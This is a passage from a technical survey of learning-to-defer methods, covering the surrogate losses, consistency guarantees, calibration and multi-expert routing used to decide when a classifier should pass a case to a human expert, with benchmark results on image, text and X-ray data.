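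They tested the idea on 200 randomly generated versions of a similar problem, each with ten features, two groups and 1,000 training cases. An expert followed the best rule for one group, and both the model and the rejector were linear. At $\alpha=0$, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than comparing two separately trained confidences, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 9.1. It also did about as well as a benchmark that was given the group of each training case. At $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, it only matched the separate method. The gain therefore came from a loss that the theorem doesn't cover. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues proved that minimizing the original loss can fail to find a model and rejector with zero error, even when the model class contains such a pair.

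Mozannar and Sontag suggest choosing $\alpha$ by training once at $\alpha=1$ on most of the data, then continuing briefly on the rest with each of several values between 0 and 10. One then picks the value and the deferral threshold that give the best system accuracy on separate validation data.

### Photographs with simulated experts

The main experiments used real images and texts but simulated experts. For CIFAR-10, the expert was always right on images from the first $k$ classes and guessed at random among all ten classes on the rest. At $k=5$, such an expert is right about 55% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened the model by using a smaller network and training it without altered copies of the images, and it reached 90.5% accuracy alone.

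They compared their loss with three alternatives. One was the comparison of two separate confidences. The second trained a rejector to recognise the expert's $k$ classes and deferred all of those images. The third was their own implementation of the mixture-of-experts loss of Madras and colleagues. The system accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | $k=2$ | $k=5$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, $\alpha=0.5$ | 91.0 | 93.7 | 98.3 |
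| Joint training, $\alpha=1$ | 91.0 | 93.4 | 97.3 |
| Two separate confidences | 90.6 | 92.5 | 97.4 |
| Deferring the expert's classes | 89.5 | 90.6 | 96.5 |
| Mixture of experts | 90.4 | 90.4 | 94.5 |

Averaged over the nine experts with $k$ from 1 to 9, joint training beat the separate confidences by about 1.1 points at $\alpha=0.5$ and by 0.5 points at $\alpha=1$. The inconsistent version, $\alpha=0.5$, did better here, probably because the expert was either perfect or guessing, so it was a good policy to defer whenever the expert knew the class.

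With the mixture-of-experts loss, the system never or almost never deferred when $k$ was below 8. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to the loss's inconsistency, but their account of the training suggests that memorisation also mattered. The network fitted the training images perfectly, so its loss on them fell to zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, and answering always looked better than deferring. Consistency is a guarantee about unlimited data, so it doesn't rule out problems of this kind.

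The largest gains came with little data. With 2,000 training images and $k=5$, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for the separate confidences. The model answered 36% of the images under joint training and 73% under the separate method. With all 50,000 training images, it answered around 72% under both. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the difference to sample complexity, the amount of data a method needs, because the separate method trains two networks.

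On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the simulated expert was right 94% of the time on the first $k$ classes and guessed on the rest. For $k$ between 30 and 90, joint training was about 1.6 points better on average than the separate confidences. With a weak expert ($k=10$), the two systems scored 78.7% and 78.5%, below the 79.3% of a model trained to classify every image itself. The jointly trained system still deferred about 11% of the images, and the expert got fewer than half of those right.

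### Hate speech and unequal errors

The text experiment used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The simulated expert's accuracy could depend on whether a language model classified a tweet as African-American English. One expert was right with probability 0.9 on both kinds of tweet. Another was right with probability 0.75 on African-American English and 0.9 on the rest, and a third had these probabilities reversed.

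Joint training showed no clear advantage here. With the three experts it scored 93.4%, 92.9% and 90.4%, against 93.2%, 92.4% and 90.6% for the separate confidences. Both methods scored well above the model alone (88.3%) and also beat each expert. They came close to a benchmark that used the expert's actual accuracy on each kind of tweet, so there was little left to gain from a better training method.

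Mozannar and Sontag also found a fairness problem that the accuracy figures did not show. They measured the gap between the two kinds of tweet in the false positive rate, the share of harmless tweets that the system flags. The gap was 0.23 for the model and 0.03 for the equally accurate expert. Combining the two raised it to 0.45 with separate confidences and 0.29 with joint training. Adding a fair expert can therefore make a system less fair, depending on which tweets the system defers.

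### Chest X-rays

CheXpert contains more than 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Mozannar and Sontag used five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and treated each as a separate yes-or-no task. They made their simulated expert more accurate when the image showed a support device, reasoning that such patients may have a medical history the radiologist knows about.

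They trained an image network for three rounds with ordinary cross-entropy and one round with $L^{\alpha}_{CE}$, choosing $\alpha$ for each condition. To set the coverage, they ranked the test images by the difference between the deferral score and the highest class score, and deferred those at the top. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the system ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

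With an expert who was always right when a device was visible and right 70% of the time otherwise, joint training reached the highest area on all five conditions. Its highest area across coverage levels was 0.016 to 0.043 above that of the method using separate confidences. A rule based only on the model's confidence did worse than both. When the expert had a 70% chance of being right on every image, the two confidence methods performed equally well, as expected. Joint training still had a small average lead, so part of its advantage must have come from something other than learning where the expert was strong.

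A radiologist can usually read these conditions from the image, so a perfect model would not need to defer. Mozannar and Sontag therefore repeated the test with the left part of every X-ray hidden from the model. All methods became much less accurate, but the differences between them remained.

### The loss on real people's answers

The accuracy of all these simulated experts depended on a visible feature, such as the class of a photograph or the presence of a device in an X-ray. The paper's only human decisions were crowdworkers' labels on CIFAR-10 images, used in a small experiment. In their conference talk, Mozannar and Sontag listed tests with real radiologists' data as ongoing work.

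Mozannar and colleagues later compared the methods on nine tasks with human answers, including chest X-rays, hate speech and distorted photographs. Using separate confidences was more accurate than using the 2020 loss on six tasks, equally accurate on one and less accurate on two. Most of the differences were below one point. The largest, 3.6 points, was on a set of only about 1,200 photographs, even though joint training had done best with scarce data in 2020. They recommend trying separate confidences first, and name the 2020 loss as an option for flexible models such as deep networks.

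Training separately also lets an organisation keep a model it already has. In *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and colleagues treat having an existing model as normal in many applications, and train only the rule for assigning cases.

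## 2021 to 2025: calibration, underfitting and limited model classes

The theorem behind the 2020 loss covers only the decisions of a system with unlimited data and unrestricted functions. Later papers found three faults outside those conditions: the loss gives poor estimates of the expert's accuracy, it trains a worse model when deferral is penalized, and it can fail to find a perfect division of work when the model and rejector must be simple. Each fault can be repaired, but repairing one can make another worse.

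### Impossible probabilities

At the minimum of the 2020 loss, the deferral output $q$ equals $p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the expert's chance of being right. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

An expert who is always right corresponds to $q=0.5$, so a correct estimate of $q$ never exceeds 0.5. But a softmax output can take any value up to 1, and training on finite data doesn't reliably keep $q$ at or below 0.5. At $q=0.55$, the estimated chance that the expert is right is $0.55/0.45=1.22$, which is not a valid probability.

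Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, measured how often this happens. Their simulated expert was right on 75% of CIFAR-10 images from five classes and on 20% of the others. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Rounding those values down to 1 still implies that the expert is always right on those images, although its chance of being right was at most 75%. After rounding, the expected calibration error (the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency) was 7.58%. Reading $q$ itself as the probability was much worse, with a gap of 37% for a different expert who knew seven classes perfectly and guessed on the rest.

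The decision to defer depends only on which output is highest, so it can be right even when the estimated probability that the expert is correct is absurd. The estimate itself matters when a hospital wants to know how likely the radiologist is to be wrong, or when the system must weigh the expert's advantage against a charge for consulting the expert.

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the single softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no problems, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. Let $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. With the logistic loss for each problem, their one-vs-all loss is

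$$-\log\sigma(g_y)-\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_k)\big)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log\sigma(g_\perp)-\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp)\big).$$

The expected value of the last two terms is lowest when $\sigma(g_\perp)=p$, and the same argument gives $\sigma(g_k)=\eta_k$ for each class. In the earlier example, with class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the ideal outputs are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The highest output again gives the optimal decision, so this loss is Bayes-consistent too.

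In the first CIFAR-10 experiment, the calibration error fell from 7.58% to 3.01%. Verma and Nalisnick also used 10,015 images of skin lesions, with a simulated expert that had extra information about each patient and was right on 74% of the images. They measured how far the distribution of the expert's predicted errors must be shifted to match that of the true errors. The distance was 26.7 for the 2020 loss and 8.0 for the new one. System accuracy did not fall, and it improved on hate speech and galaxy classification. The drawback is that the class outputs no longer have to sum to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all training may do poorly when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

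### Keeping the softmax

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the impossible estimates of expert accuracy, those above 1, to the symmetry of the loss. The 2020 loss treats deferral as another class, but the class probabilities must sum to 1, while the expert's accuracy can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of them. They proved that any consistent loss built in the same way from a symmetric multiclass loss has an estimator with no upper limit. Any bounded version only modifies that estimator, for example by rounding values above 1 down to 1.

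Even a one-vs-all loss has this fault when used in the 2020 construction. Whenever the expert is right, the construction adds a second copy of the loss with deferral as the correct answer, which also pushes every class output down. The ideal outputs are therefore again $\eta_k/(1+p)$ and $p/(1+p)$. Verma and Nalisnick avoided the problem by keeping the prediction of whether the expert is right separate from the class predictions.

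The alternative of Cao and colleagues applies an ordinary softmax to the $K$ classes and defines the deferral output as

$$s_\perp=\frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g_k}-\max_{k}e^{g_k}}.$$

The denominator leaves out only the largest class term, so it is never smaller than the numerator and the output cannot exceed 1. When the deferral score ties with the highest class score, the two outputs are also equal, so comparing outputs gives the same decision as comparing scores. Suppose the exponentials of the class scores are 7, 2 and 1, and that of the deferral score is 12. The class outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the deferral output is $12/(22-7)=0.8$. Training combines cross-entropy on the true class with the logistic loss on whether the expert was right. Cao and colleagues proved that the result is Bayes-consistent and recovers all the probabilities.

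They compared the losses on CIFAR-100 with an expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the other 40:

| Loss | System error | Coverage | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 loss | 18.7% | 40.3% | 11.1% |
| One-vs-all | 19.6% | 70.4% | 7.3% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 19.3% | 84.7% | 6.0% |

The errors are close, but the model trained with the new loss defers far fewer images to the expert. When the expert could take only 10% of the images, the model had to answer many it would otherwise have deferred. Its error then rose to 59.4% with the 2020 loss and 31.9% with one-vs-all, but only to 22.9% with the asymmetric softmax. Cao and colleagues proved that a low value of their surrogate guarantees a good classifier on all cases, including the deferred ones. This is useful when the expert is unavailable, but it can be a drawback for a model too simple to fit both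 the deferred cases and the others well.

### A charge that blurs the labels

Suppose each deferral carries a charge $c$ in addition to the cost of the expert's mistakes. The general 2020 surrogate weights each option by how much it saves over the most expensive one. When the expert is wrong, deferring costs $1+c$ and is the most expensive option. The true class therefore gets weight $1+c$ and deferral gets 0, but every wrong class now gets weight $c$, because answering wrongly is still cheaper than deferring. For such a case the loss is

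$$-(1+c)\log s_y-c\sum_{k\neq y}\log s_k.$$

In 2022, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, identified the second term as a form of label smoothing. This is a training practice that replaces the true label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over all classes. A little smoothing is common, but here the amount depends on the charge and the number of classes. At an input where the expert is always wrong, the ideal outputs are

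$$s_k=\frac{\eta_k+c}{1+Kc}.$$

With 100 classes and a charge of 0.1, a class that is certain to be correct gets an output of only 0.10 and each other class gets 0.009, compared with 1 and 0 without the charge. The classes keep the same order, so the loss remains consistent. But the gap between the right class and the wrong ones shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and a network trained on finite data can easily confuse them.

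Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as the expert, and varied the penalty for deferring to the expert from 0 to 1. As the penalty rose, the small network underfitted. Its accuracy fell even on its training images, and its class probabilities became steadily more spread out. The one-vs-all loss, when extended to include this penalty, has a similar smoothing term and also underfits.

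Their remedy is to keep the charge out of the model's training. One version estimates the class probabilities, $\hat\eta_k(x)$, and the expert's probability of error, $\hat e(x)$, without any charge. The system then defers when

$$1-\max_k\hat\eta_k(x)\;\geq\;\hat e(x)+c.$$

The same two estimates serve for every value of $c$, so changing the expert's price requires no retraining. Narasimhan and colleagues bound the rule's excess loss by $1+c$ times the average error in the class probabilities, summed over classes, plus twice the average error in $\hat e$, so the calibration faults described above matter here. They use softmax cross-entropy for the classes and a separate logistic loss for the expert, which Cao and colleagues later joined through a shared denominator.

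The second version freezes the model $h$ and trains only a deferral score $a(x)$, with deferral when $a(x)>0$. It minimises

$$\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\log\big(1+e^{-a(x)}\big)+\big(c+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big)\log\big(1+e^{a(x)}\big).$$

If the deferral penalty $c$ is 0.1 and only the expert is right, the weights are 1 in favour of deferring and 0.1 against. If both are right, the weights are 0 in favour and 0.1 against, so training favours the model. The penalty enters only the rejector's loss, so it can no longer smooth the labels used to train the model. Predicting whether the model or the expert is better may also be easier than estimating the expert's error rate.

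Neither version lets the final model adapt to the charge. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) keeps joint training and proposes a consistent loss that mitigates underfitting. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), the loss removes the smoothing term by using intermediate results from training. Work on the post-hoc approach also continues, for instance in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*.

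### When a perfect linear pair exists

The 2023 paper by Mozannar and colleagues dealt with simple models. Models that need little data are useful here because both labels and expert predictions are expensive to collect, and many practitioners train only a linear layer on top of an existing network. For two classes, a linear model is a halfspace, meaning that it predicts one class on one side of a flat boundary and the other class on the other side. A linear rejector defers everything on one side of its own boundary.

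A learning-to-defer problem is realizable if some deferral rule and classifier make no errors together, with the expert right on every deferred case and the classifier right on the rest. For ordinary classification without deferral, linear programming quickly finds a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm for learning to defer can guarantee a linear pair with an error even slightly below one half, even when a perfect linear pair exists. Few researchers expect NP = RP to hold, because it would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems widely believed to be hard.

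The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. Points are labelled 1 if they lie in the overlap of two unknown halfspaces, $A$ and $B$, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find two halfspaces whose overlap reproduces the labels better than chance. Adding an expert who always answers 0 turns this into a deferral problem. If the model predicts 1 exactly when a point is in $A$, and the rejector defers every point outside $B$, the pair has zero error. The deferred points are all labelled 0, so the expert is correct. The remaining points lie in $B$, so the model is correct to predict 1 for those in $A$ and 0 for the others.

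Conversely, any linear pair produces a 1 only where the model predicts 1 and the rejector does not defer, which is the overlap of two halfspaces. A fast algorithm for deferral would therefore also solve the hard problem. This is a worst-case result over all arrangements of the data, so it doesn't rule out methods that work on most practical problems.

### Solving the linear problem exactly

For moderate amounts of data, one can still search for the best linear pair directly. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. Let $w$ and $v$ be the weights of the model and the rejector, with labels $y_i=\pm1$. For each training case, $t_i$ is 1 if the model is wrong, $r_i$ is 1 if the system defers, and $u_i$ is the model's error that counts towards the total. The program minimises

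$$\sum_i\big(u_i+r_i\,\mathbf{1}[m_i\neq y_i]\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i\geq t_i-r_i,\quad u_i\geq0.$$

The model's error should count only when the system does not defer, which would normally require the product $(1-r_i)\,t_i$. Since both variables are 0 or 1, this product equals $\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)$, and two linear constraints can express that. Further constraints tie these variables to the weights:

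$$C\,t_i\geq\gamma-y_i\,w\cdot x_i,$$

$$C(r_i-1)+\gamma r_i\;\leq\;v\cdot x_i\;\leq\;C r_i+\gamma(r_i-1).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a small positive margin and $C$ is a large constant. If the model is wrong on case $i$, then $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ is negative, which makes the right-hand side of the first constraint positive, so $t_i$ must be 1. The second line requires the rejector's score to be at least $\gamma$ if $r_i=1$ and at most $-\gamma$ if $r_i=0$. Users can add other linear constraints, such as equal error rates for two groups or a limit on the share of deferred cases.

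On noisy artificial data with 1,000 training cases, the best achievable test error was about 7.5%. The program reached 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method, the 2020 loss. Because the program minimises training errors exactly, part of the gap between 11.2% and 7.5% probably comes from overfitting, and Mozannar and colleagues stress that its regularisation needs tuning. Its running time limits it to moderately sized problems.

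### A loss that accepts either right choice

When the expert is right, the 2020 loss is lowest if the model gives deferral and the true class equal outputs. The loss therefore favors splitting the output between them, even when the best linear pair of classifier and deferral rule would leave the case entirely to the expert.

Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss called RealizableSurrogate, which adds the acceptable outputs before taking the logarithm:

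$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big(s_y+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,s_\perp\big).$$

If the output is 0.6 for the true class and 0.3 for deferral, and the expert is right, the loss is $-2\log(0.6+0.3)=0.21$. This loss falls to 0 if either output reaches 1. If the expert is wrong, only the output for the true class counts, and the loss is $-2\log0.6=1.02$.

This loss is realizable-consistent for any class of functions that is closed under scaling, such as linear functions. Suppose some scores in the class make no errors. Multiplying them by ever larger constants drives the highest output towards 1 without changing any decision. That output always belongs to a right option, so the average loss approaches 0. Whenever the system errs, some wrong option has an output at least as high as each right one. There are at most two right options, so their outputs total at most $2/3$ and the loss is at least $-2\log(2/3)=0.81$.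 The average loss can therefore be 0 only if the system makes no errors.

This loss doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because it is not convex and gradient descent may stop short of the minimum. On realizable linear data, Mozannar and colleagues found that gradient descent still reached zero training error. In their benchmark on such data, a tuned version of the loss reached 97.9% test accuracy, against 89.1% for the 2020 loss and 91.8% for one-vs-all. They write that all earlier approaches fail in this setting, but in their own results the mixture-of-experts loss of Madras and colleagues reached 99.2%. That loss is also realizable-consistent, though not Bayes-consistent.

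### Bounds for a given class of functions

Realizable consistency applies only when a perfect pair exists, which is rare with real data. An H-consistency bound covers every distribution. Let $D(g)$ be the system loss of the scores $g$ and $S(g)$ their surrogate loss, and let $D^*_H$ and $S^*_H$ be the lowest values of each within the class $H$. The bound has the form

$$D(g)-D^*_H+M_D\;\leq\;\Gamma\big(S(g)-S^*_H+M_S\big),$$

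where $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. If $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$ and the gaps $M_D$ and $M_S$ are zero, a surrogate loss within 0.02 of its minimum guarantees a system loss within 0.2 of the best. To guarantee 0.02, the surrogate would have to be within 0.0002.

$M_D$ and $M_S$ are minimizability gaps. Each is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single member of $H$ can reach and the average loss from choosing the best member of $H$ separately for each input. With unrestricted functions, both gaps are zero, so an H-consistency bound implies Bayes-consistency. With linear functions, $M_S$ can be large, and the bound then allows many errors even when the surrogate loss is at its minimum.

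In ordinary classification, the gap for common losses vanishes when a perfect classifier exists, so an H-consistency bound also gives realizable consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) point out in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that this implication does not hold for deferral. The 2020 loss has an H-consistency bound but is not realizable-consistent.

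Mozannar and colleagues had left open whether RealizableSurrogate is Bayes-consistent, and whether any loss could have both kinds of consistency. To find one, Mao and colleagues rewrote the system loss for a single case. If deferring costs $c$, which may include the expert's error and a charge, the loss equals

$$c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{choice}\neq y]+(1-c)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{choice is neither }y\text{ nor}\perp].$$

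A correct answer makes both terms 0, a wrong answer gives $c+(1-c)=1$, and deferral gives $c$. They then replaced the two indicators with smooth functions:

$$c\,\Psi(s_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(s_y+s_\perp).$$

The choice $\Psi(t)=1-t$ has all the guarantees. For plain errors, its expected value at $x$ is

$$1-\sum_k\eta_k s_k-p\,s_\perp.$$

The surrogate loss is lowest when all the output goes to the option most likely to be right, which is the optimal rule. The option the system chooses has an output of at least $1/(K+1)$, so the excess system loss is at most $K+1$ times the excess surrogate loss. The scaling argument for RealizableSurrogate also gives realizable consistency here, and the results extend to deferral costs that include a charge.

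These guarantees have drawbacks in practice. The bound weakens as the number of classes grows. Training can also be slow to correct bad mistakes, because the gradient is almost zero when the right option has an output near 0. The ideal outputs are all 0 or 1, so they can't be used to estimate how likely the expert is to be right.

Mao and colleagues also claim Bayes-consistency for $\Psi(t)=-\log t$, which for plain errors is half of RealizableSurrogate, and so report the question about that loss as settled. A small example contradicts this. Take two classes with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 and an expert who always names the first. The expected loss is

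$$-0.55\log(s_1+s_\perp)-0.45\log s_2,$$

which is lowest whenever $s_2=0.45$ and the other two outputs sum to 0.55. If they are 0.275 each, the loss is at its minimum, but the system answers with the second class and errs 55% of the time instead of 45%.

The problem also occurs when there is only one minimiser. With class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an expert who is right 72% of the time on either class, the loss is minimised by outputs of about 0.476 and 0.143 for the classes and 0.381 for deferral. The system then answers instead of deferring, although the expert is more likely to be right. RealizableSurrogate therefore doesn't have both kinds of consistency, although another loss does.

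### Guarantees and benchmark results

In the table, a dash means that the papers above give no result. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* takes up such guarantees for several experts.

| Loss | Bayes-consistent | Realizable-consistent | H-consistency bound | Estimates the expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (2017) | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2020 loss, $\alpha=1$ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but can exceed 1 |
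| One-vs-all (2022) | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Asymmetric softmax (2023) | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| RealizableSurrogate (2023) | No, despite the 2024 claim | Yes | No, despite the 2024 claim | No |
| $\Psi(t)=1-t$ (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Benchmark results match the theory best when they directly measure the property it guarantees. The losses with bounded estimates generally had lower calibration errors, and the two realizable-consistent losses performed best on realizable artificial data. Accuracy on real tasks separates the losses less clearly. Mao and colleagues compared six losses on hate speech, reoffending and small photographs, with three runs each. The best and worst average accuracies differed by 0.6 points on hate speech, 0.8 on reoffending and 0.55 on the photographs, while the standard deviation of a single method reached 2.3 points. Coverage varied much more, from 45% to 59%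 on hate speech, so losses with similar accuracy can require very different amounts of expert work.

The larger benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues gives no clear ranking either. Their tuned loss adds ordinary cross-entropy to RealizableSurrogate, which helps when data are scarce but removes the guarantee of realizable consistency. It was the most accurate on three of the nine tasks with human answers, while a plain threshold on the model's confidence, which ignores the expert, was the most accurate on four. All these comparisons come from researchers proposing one of the losses.

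## 2021 to 2026: choosing among several experts

A hospital usually has several radiologists with different strengths. When there are several experts, a router replaces the rejector. For each case, it either keeps the model's answer or selects the expert who should decide. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) considers both accuracy and bias in this problem.

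Let $m_j$ be the answer of expert $j$, one of $J$ experts, and let $p_j(x)=P(m_j=y\mid x)$ be that expert's chance of being right. The optimal router compares $\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$ with $p_1(x),\dots,p_J(x)$ and sends the case to the model or expert with the largest value. This rule does not account for how many cases each expert has time for, which a later section covers.

An expert with low overall accuracy can still improve such a system. Suppose we add a second expert to the invented example with case types A, B and C, and this expert is right on 90% of type C cases and 70% of the others. The new expert's overall accuracy is 74%, lower than that of the model and the first expert. Yet sending type C cases to the new expert raises the system's accuracy from 88.4% to 94.0%.

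### One softmax for classes and experts

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, write the system loss with a separate cost $c_j$ for each expert:

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{choice is a wrong class}]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}c_j(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{choice is}\perp_j].$$

Here $\perp_j$ means deferring to expert $j$. The cost can combine the expert's error with a charge, as in $c_j=\alpha_j\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]+\beta_j$. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the choice, the loss equals

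$$\mathbf{1}[\text{choice}\neq y]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{choice}\neq\perp_j].$$

Suppose there are two experts and only the first is right. This expression then equals 1 for predicting the correct class or deferring to the first expert, and 2 for predicting a wrong class or deferring to the second expert. Subtracting 1 gives the true losses of 0 and 1.

Each indicator is now an ordinary classification error over $K+J$ options, so any standard surrogate can replace it. With cross-entropy and plain errors, the result is

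$$-\log s_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\log s_{\perp_j}.$$

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick proposed this extension of the 2020 loss, along with a one-vs-all version, in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2023). These were the first Bayes-consistent losses for several experts. The paper also showed that an earlier mixture-of-experts method for this problem was inconsistent. Mao and colleagues added an H-consistency bound. For the cross-entropy surrogate, if the model class contains the best possible functions, the excess system loss is at most $\sqrt2\,(J+1)$ times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The guarantee therefore weakens as the number of experts, $J$, grows.

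### Two experts who know the same cases

The expert terms in this loss add up even when the experts are interchangeable. At the minimum, the outputs are

$$s_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\sum_i p_i},\qquad s_{\perp_j}=\frac{p_j}{1+\sum_i p_i}.$$

Take again three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time. Then add experts who always give the same answer as the first:

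| Ideal output | One expert | Two identical experts | Ten identical experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0.389 | 0.269 | 0.078 |
| Second class | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.022 |
| Third class | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Each expert | 0.444 | 0.308 | 0.089 |

The copies add no information and leave the optimal decision unchanged, but they lower every output. The gap between the two most probable classes shrinks from 0.278 to 0.056. The formula $q/(1-q)$ recovers an expert's accuracy from the output $q$ when there is only one expert, but with two it gives 0.44 instead of 0.8. The correct formula divides by one minus the sum of all expert outputs, so an error in one expert's output affects the accuracy estimates for all of them.

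*When More Experts Hurt* blames this flattening for a model that gets worse as experts join. That can't be the whole explanation. The first class remains 3.5 times as probable as the second in every column, so the ideal difference between their scores before the softmax stays the same. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, look at the training updates instead. If $n$ experts are right on a case, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is

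$$(1+n)\,s_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y].$$

A case that six of eight experts get right therefore carries seven times the weight it would in ordinary training. Such cases tend to be easy, and their extra weight reduces the influence of cases where the choice between model and expert is close.

*When More Experts Hurt* shows the damage clearly on ImageNet, using simulated experts who each specialised in different dog breeds. Under the softmax loss, system error rose from 42.7% with 4 experts to 48.0% with 20. The model answered about 89% of the images itself in both cases, so its own answers must account for most of the rise. Under the one-vs-all loss, error rose even more, from 45.8% to 66.6%. Neither explanation fits that result, because one-vs-all has the right ideal outputs and updates each score independently. A plausible cause is that all the outputs share the lower layers of the network, where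 twenty expert terms compete with the class terms.

### Rewarding one correct expert

The remedy in *When More Experts Hurt*, called PiCCE, rewards only one expert per case. Among the experts who were right, it picks the one with the highest current score, $j^*$, and minimises

$$-\log s_y-\log s_{\perp_{j^*}},$$

without the second term if no expert was right. Each case now has at most two terms, however large the pool. With 20 dog experts, the error fell from 48.0% to 41.3%.

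The same paper tested the losses on two image collections labelled by real people. On MiceBone, when the number of annotators increased from two to eight, the error rose from 15.2% to 16.7% with the softmax loss but fell from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. On Chaoyang, adding annotators raised the error with both losses, from 1.3% to 3.4% for softmax and from 1.2% to 2.0% for PiCCE. All figures are averages of three runs.

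PiCCE's consistency proof requires that the best expert raise the chance that at least one expert in a group is right by more than any other expert does. The paper calls this condition mild, but PiCCE can fail badly without it. Suppose two classes are equally likely at some input. One expert always names the first class, another always names the second, and a third is right 75% of the time whichever class is true. The optimal system defers to the third expert and is wrong a quarter of the time. Minimizing PiCCE instead gives the third expert an output of 0 and gives both classes and the other two experts outputs of 0.25, so the resulting system is wrong half the time. Its expected PiCCE loss is 2.77, compared with 2.82 for the best outputs that rank the third expert first.

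This happens because the two one-sided experts cover every case between them, so minimizing the loss never requires the third. Montreuil and colleagues describe a related problem during training. When two experts are both right, PiCCE raises the score of the one already ahead and lowers the other's, so a small initial lead can become permanent. In their simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right.

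### The 2025 loss for one-stage training

The softmax loss for several experts is not realizable-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended their single-expert loss of the previous year to fix this. For plain errors, if $n$ experts are right, the new loss is

$$(1-n)\,\Psi(s_y)+\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\Psi(s_y+s_{\perp_j}).$$

With two correct experts, the first term has a weight of $-1$. If $\Psi(t)=-\log t$, the loss then falls without limit as $s_y$ approaches 0, and training could lower it by ruling out the correct class. The realizability theorem therefore requires $\Psi$ to approach 1 at 0 and 0 at 1. The choice $\Psi(t)=1-t$ satisfies this and reduces the loss to

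$$1-s_y-\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}s_{\perp_j}.$$

Mao and colleagues proved that this version is Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent and has an H-consistency bound. As with the single-expert version, training with it corrects bad mistakes slowly. Montreuil and colleagues calculate that if the right options have a total output of $S$, the total gradient raising their scores is $S(1-S)$, which is at most 0.25.

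### Separate outputs for the model and each expert

Montreuil and colleagues propose to stop making classes and experts compete in one softmax. Their loss uses a softmax $p$ for the classes only, and for each expert a separate estimate $u_j$ of the chance of being right:

$$-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\log u_j+\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]\log(1-u_j)\Big).$$

The system compares the highest class probability with the highest $u_j$. In the example with identical experts, the ideal outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the classes and 0.8 for each expert, however many experts there are. Narasimhan and colleagues had already separated the two estimates in this way for a single expert.

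The excess system loss is at most $\max\{2\sqrt2,\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\}$ times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. This constant does not grow with the number of experts $J$ if $\lambda$ rises in proportion to $J$. But then the total weight of the expert terms also grows, which may bring back the competition for shared layers. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1 and eight experts, the constant is 4, close to the paper's 4.2 for the softmax loss with plain errors.

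The main test used CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who tended to be right on the same images. System accuracies, in per cent, averaged over four runs, were:

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
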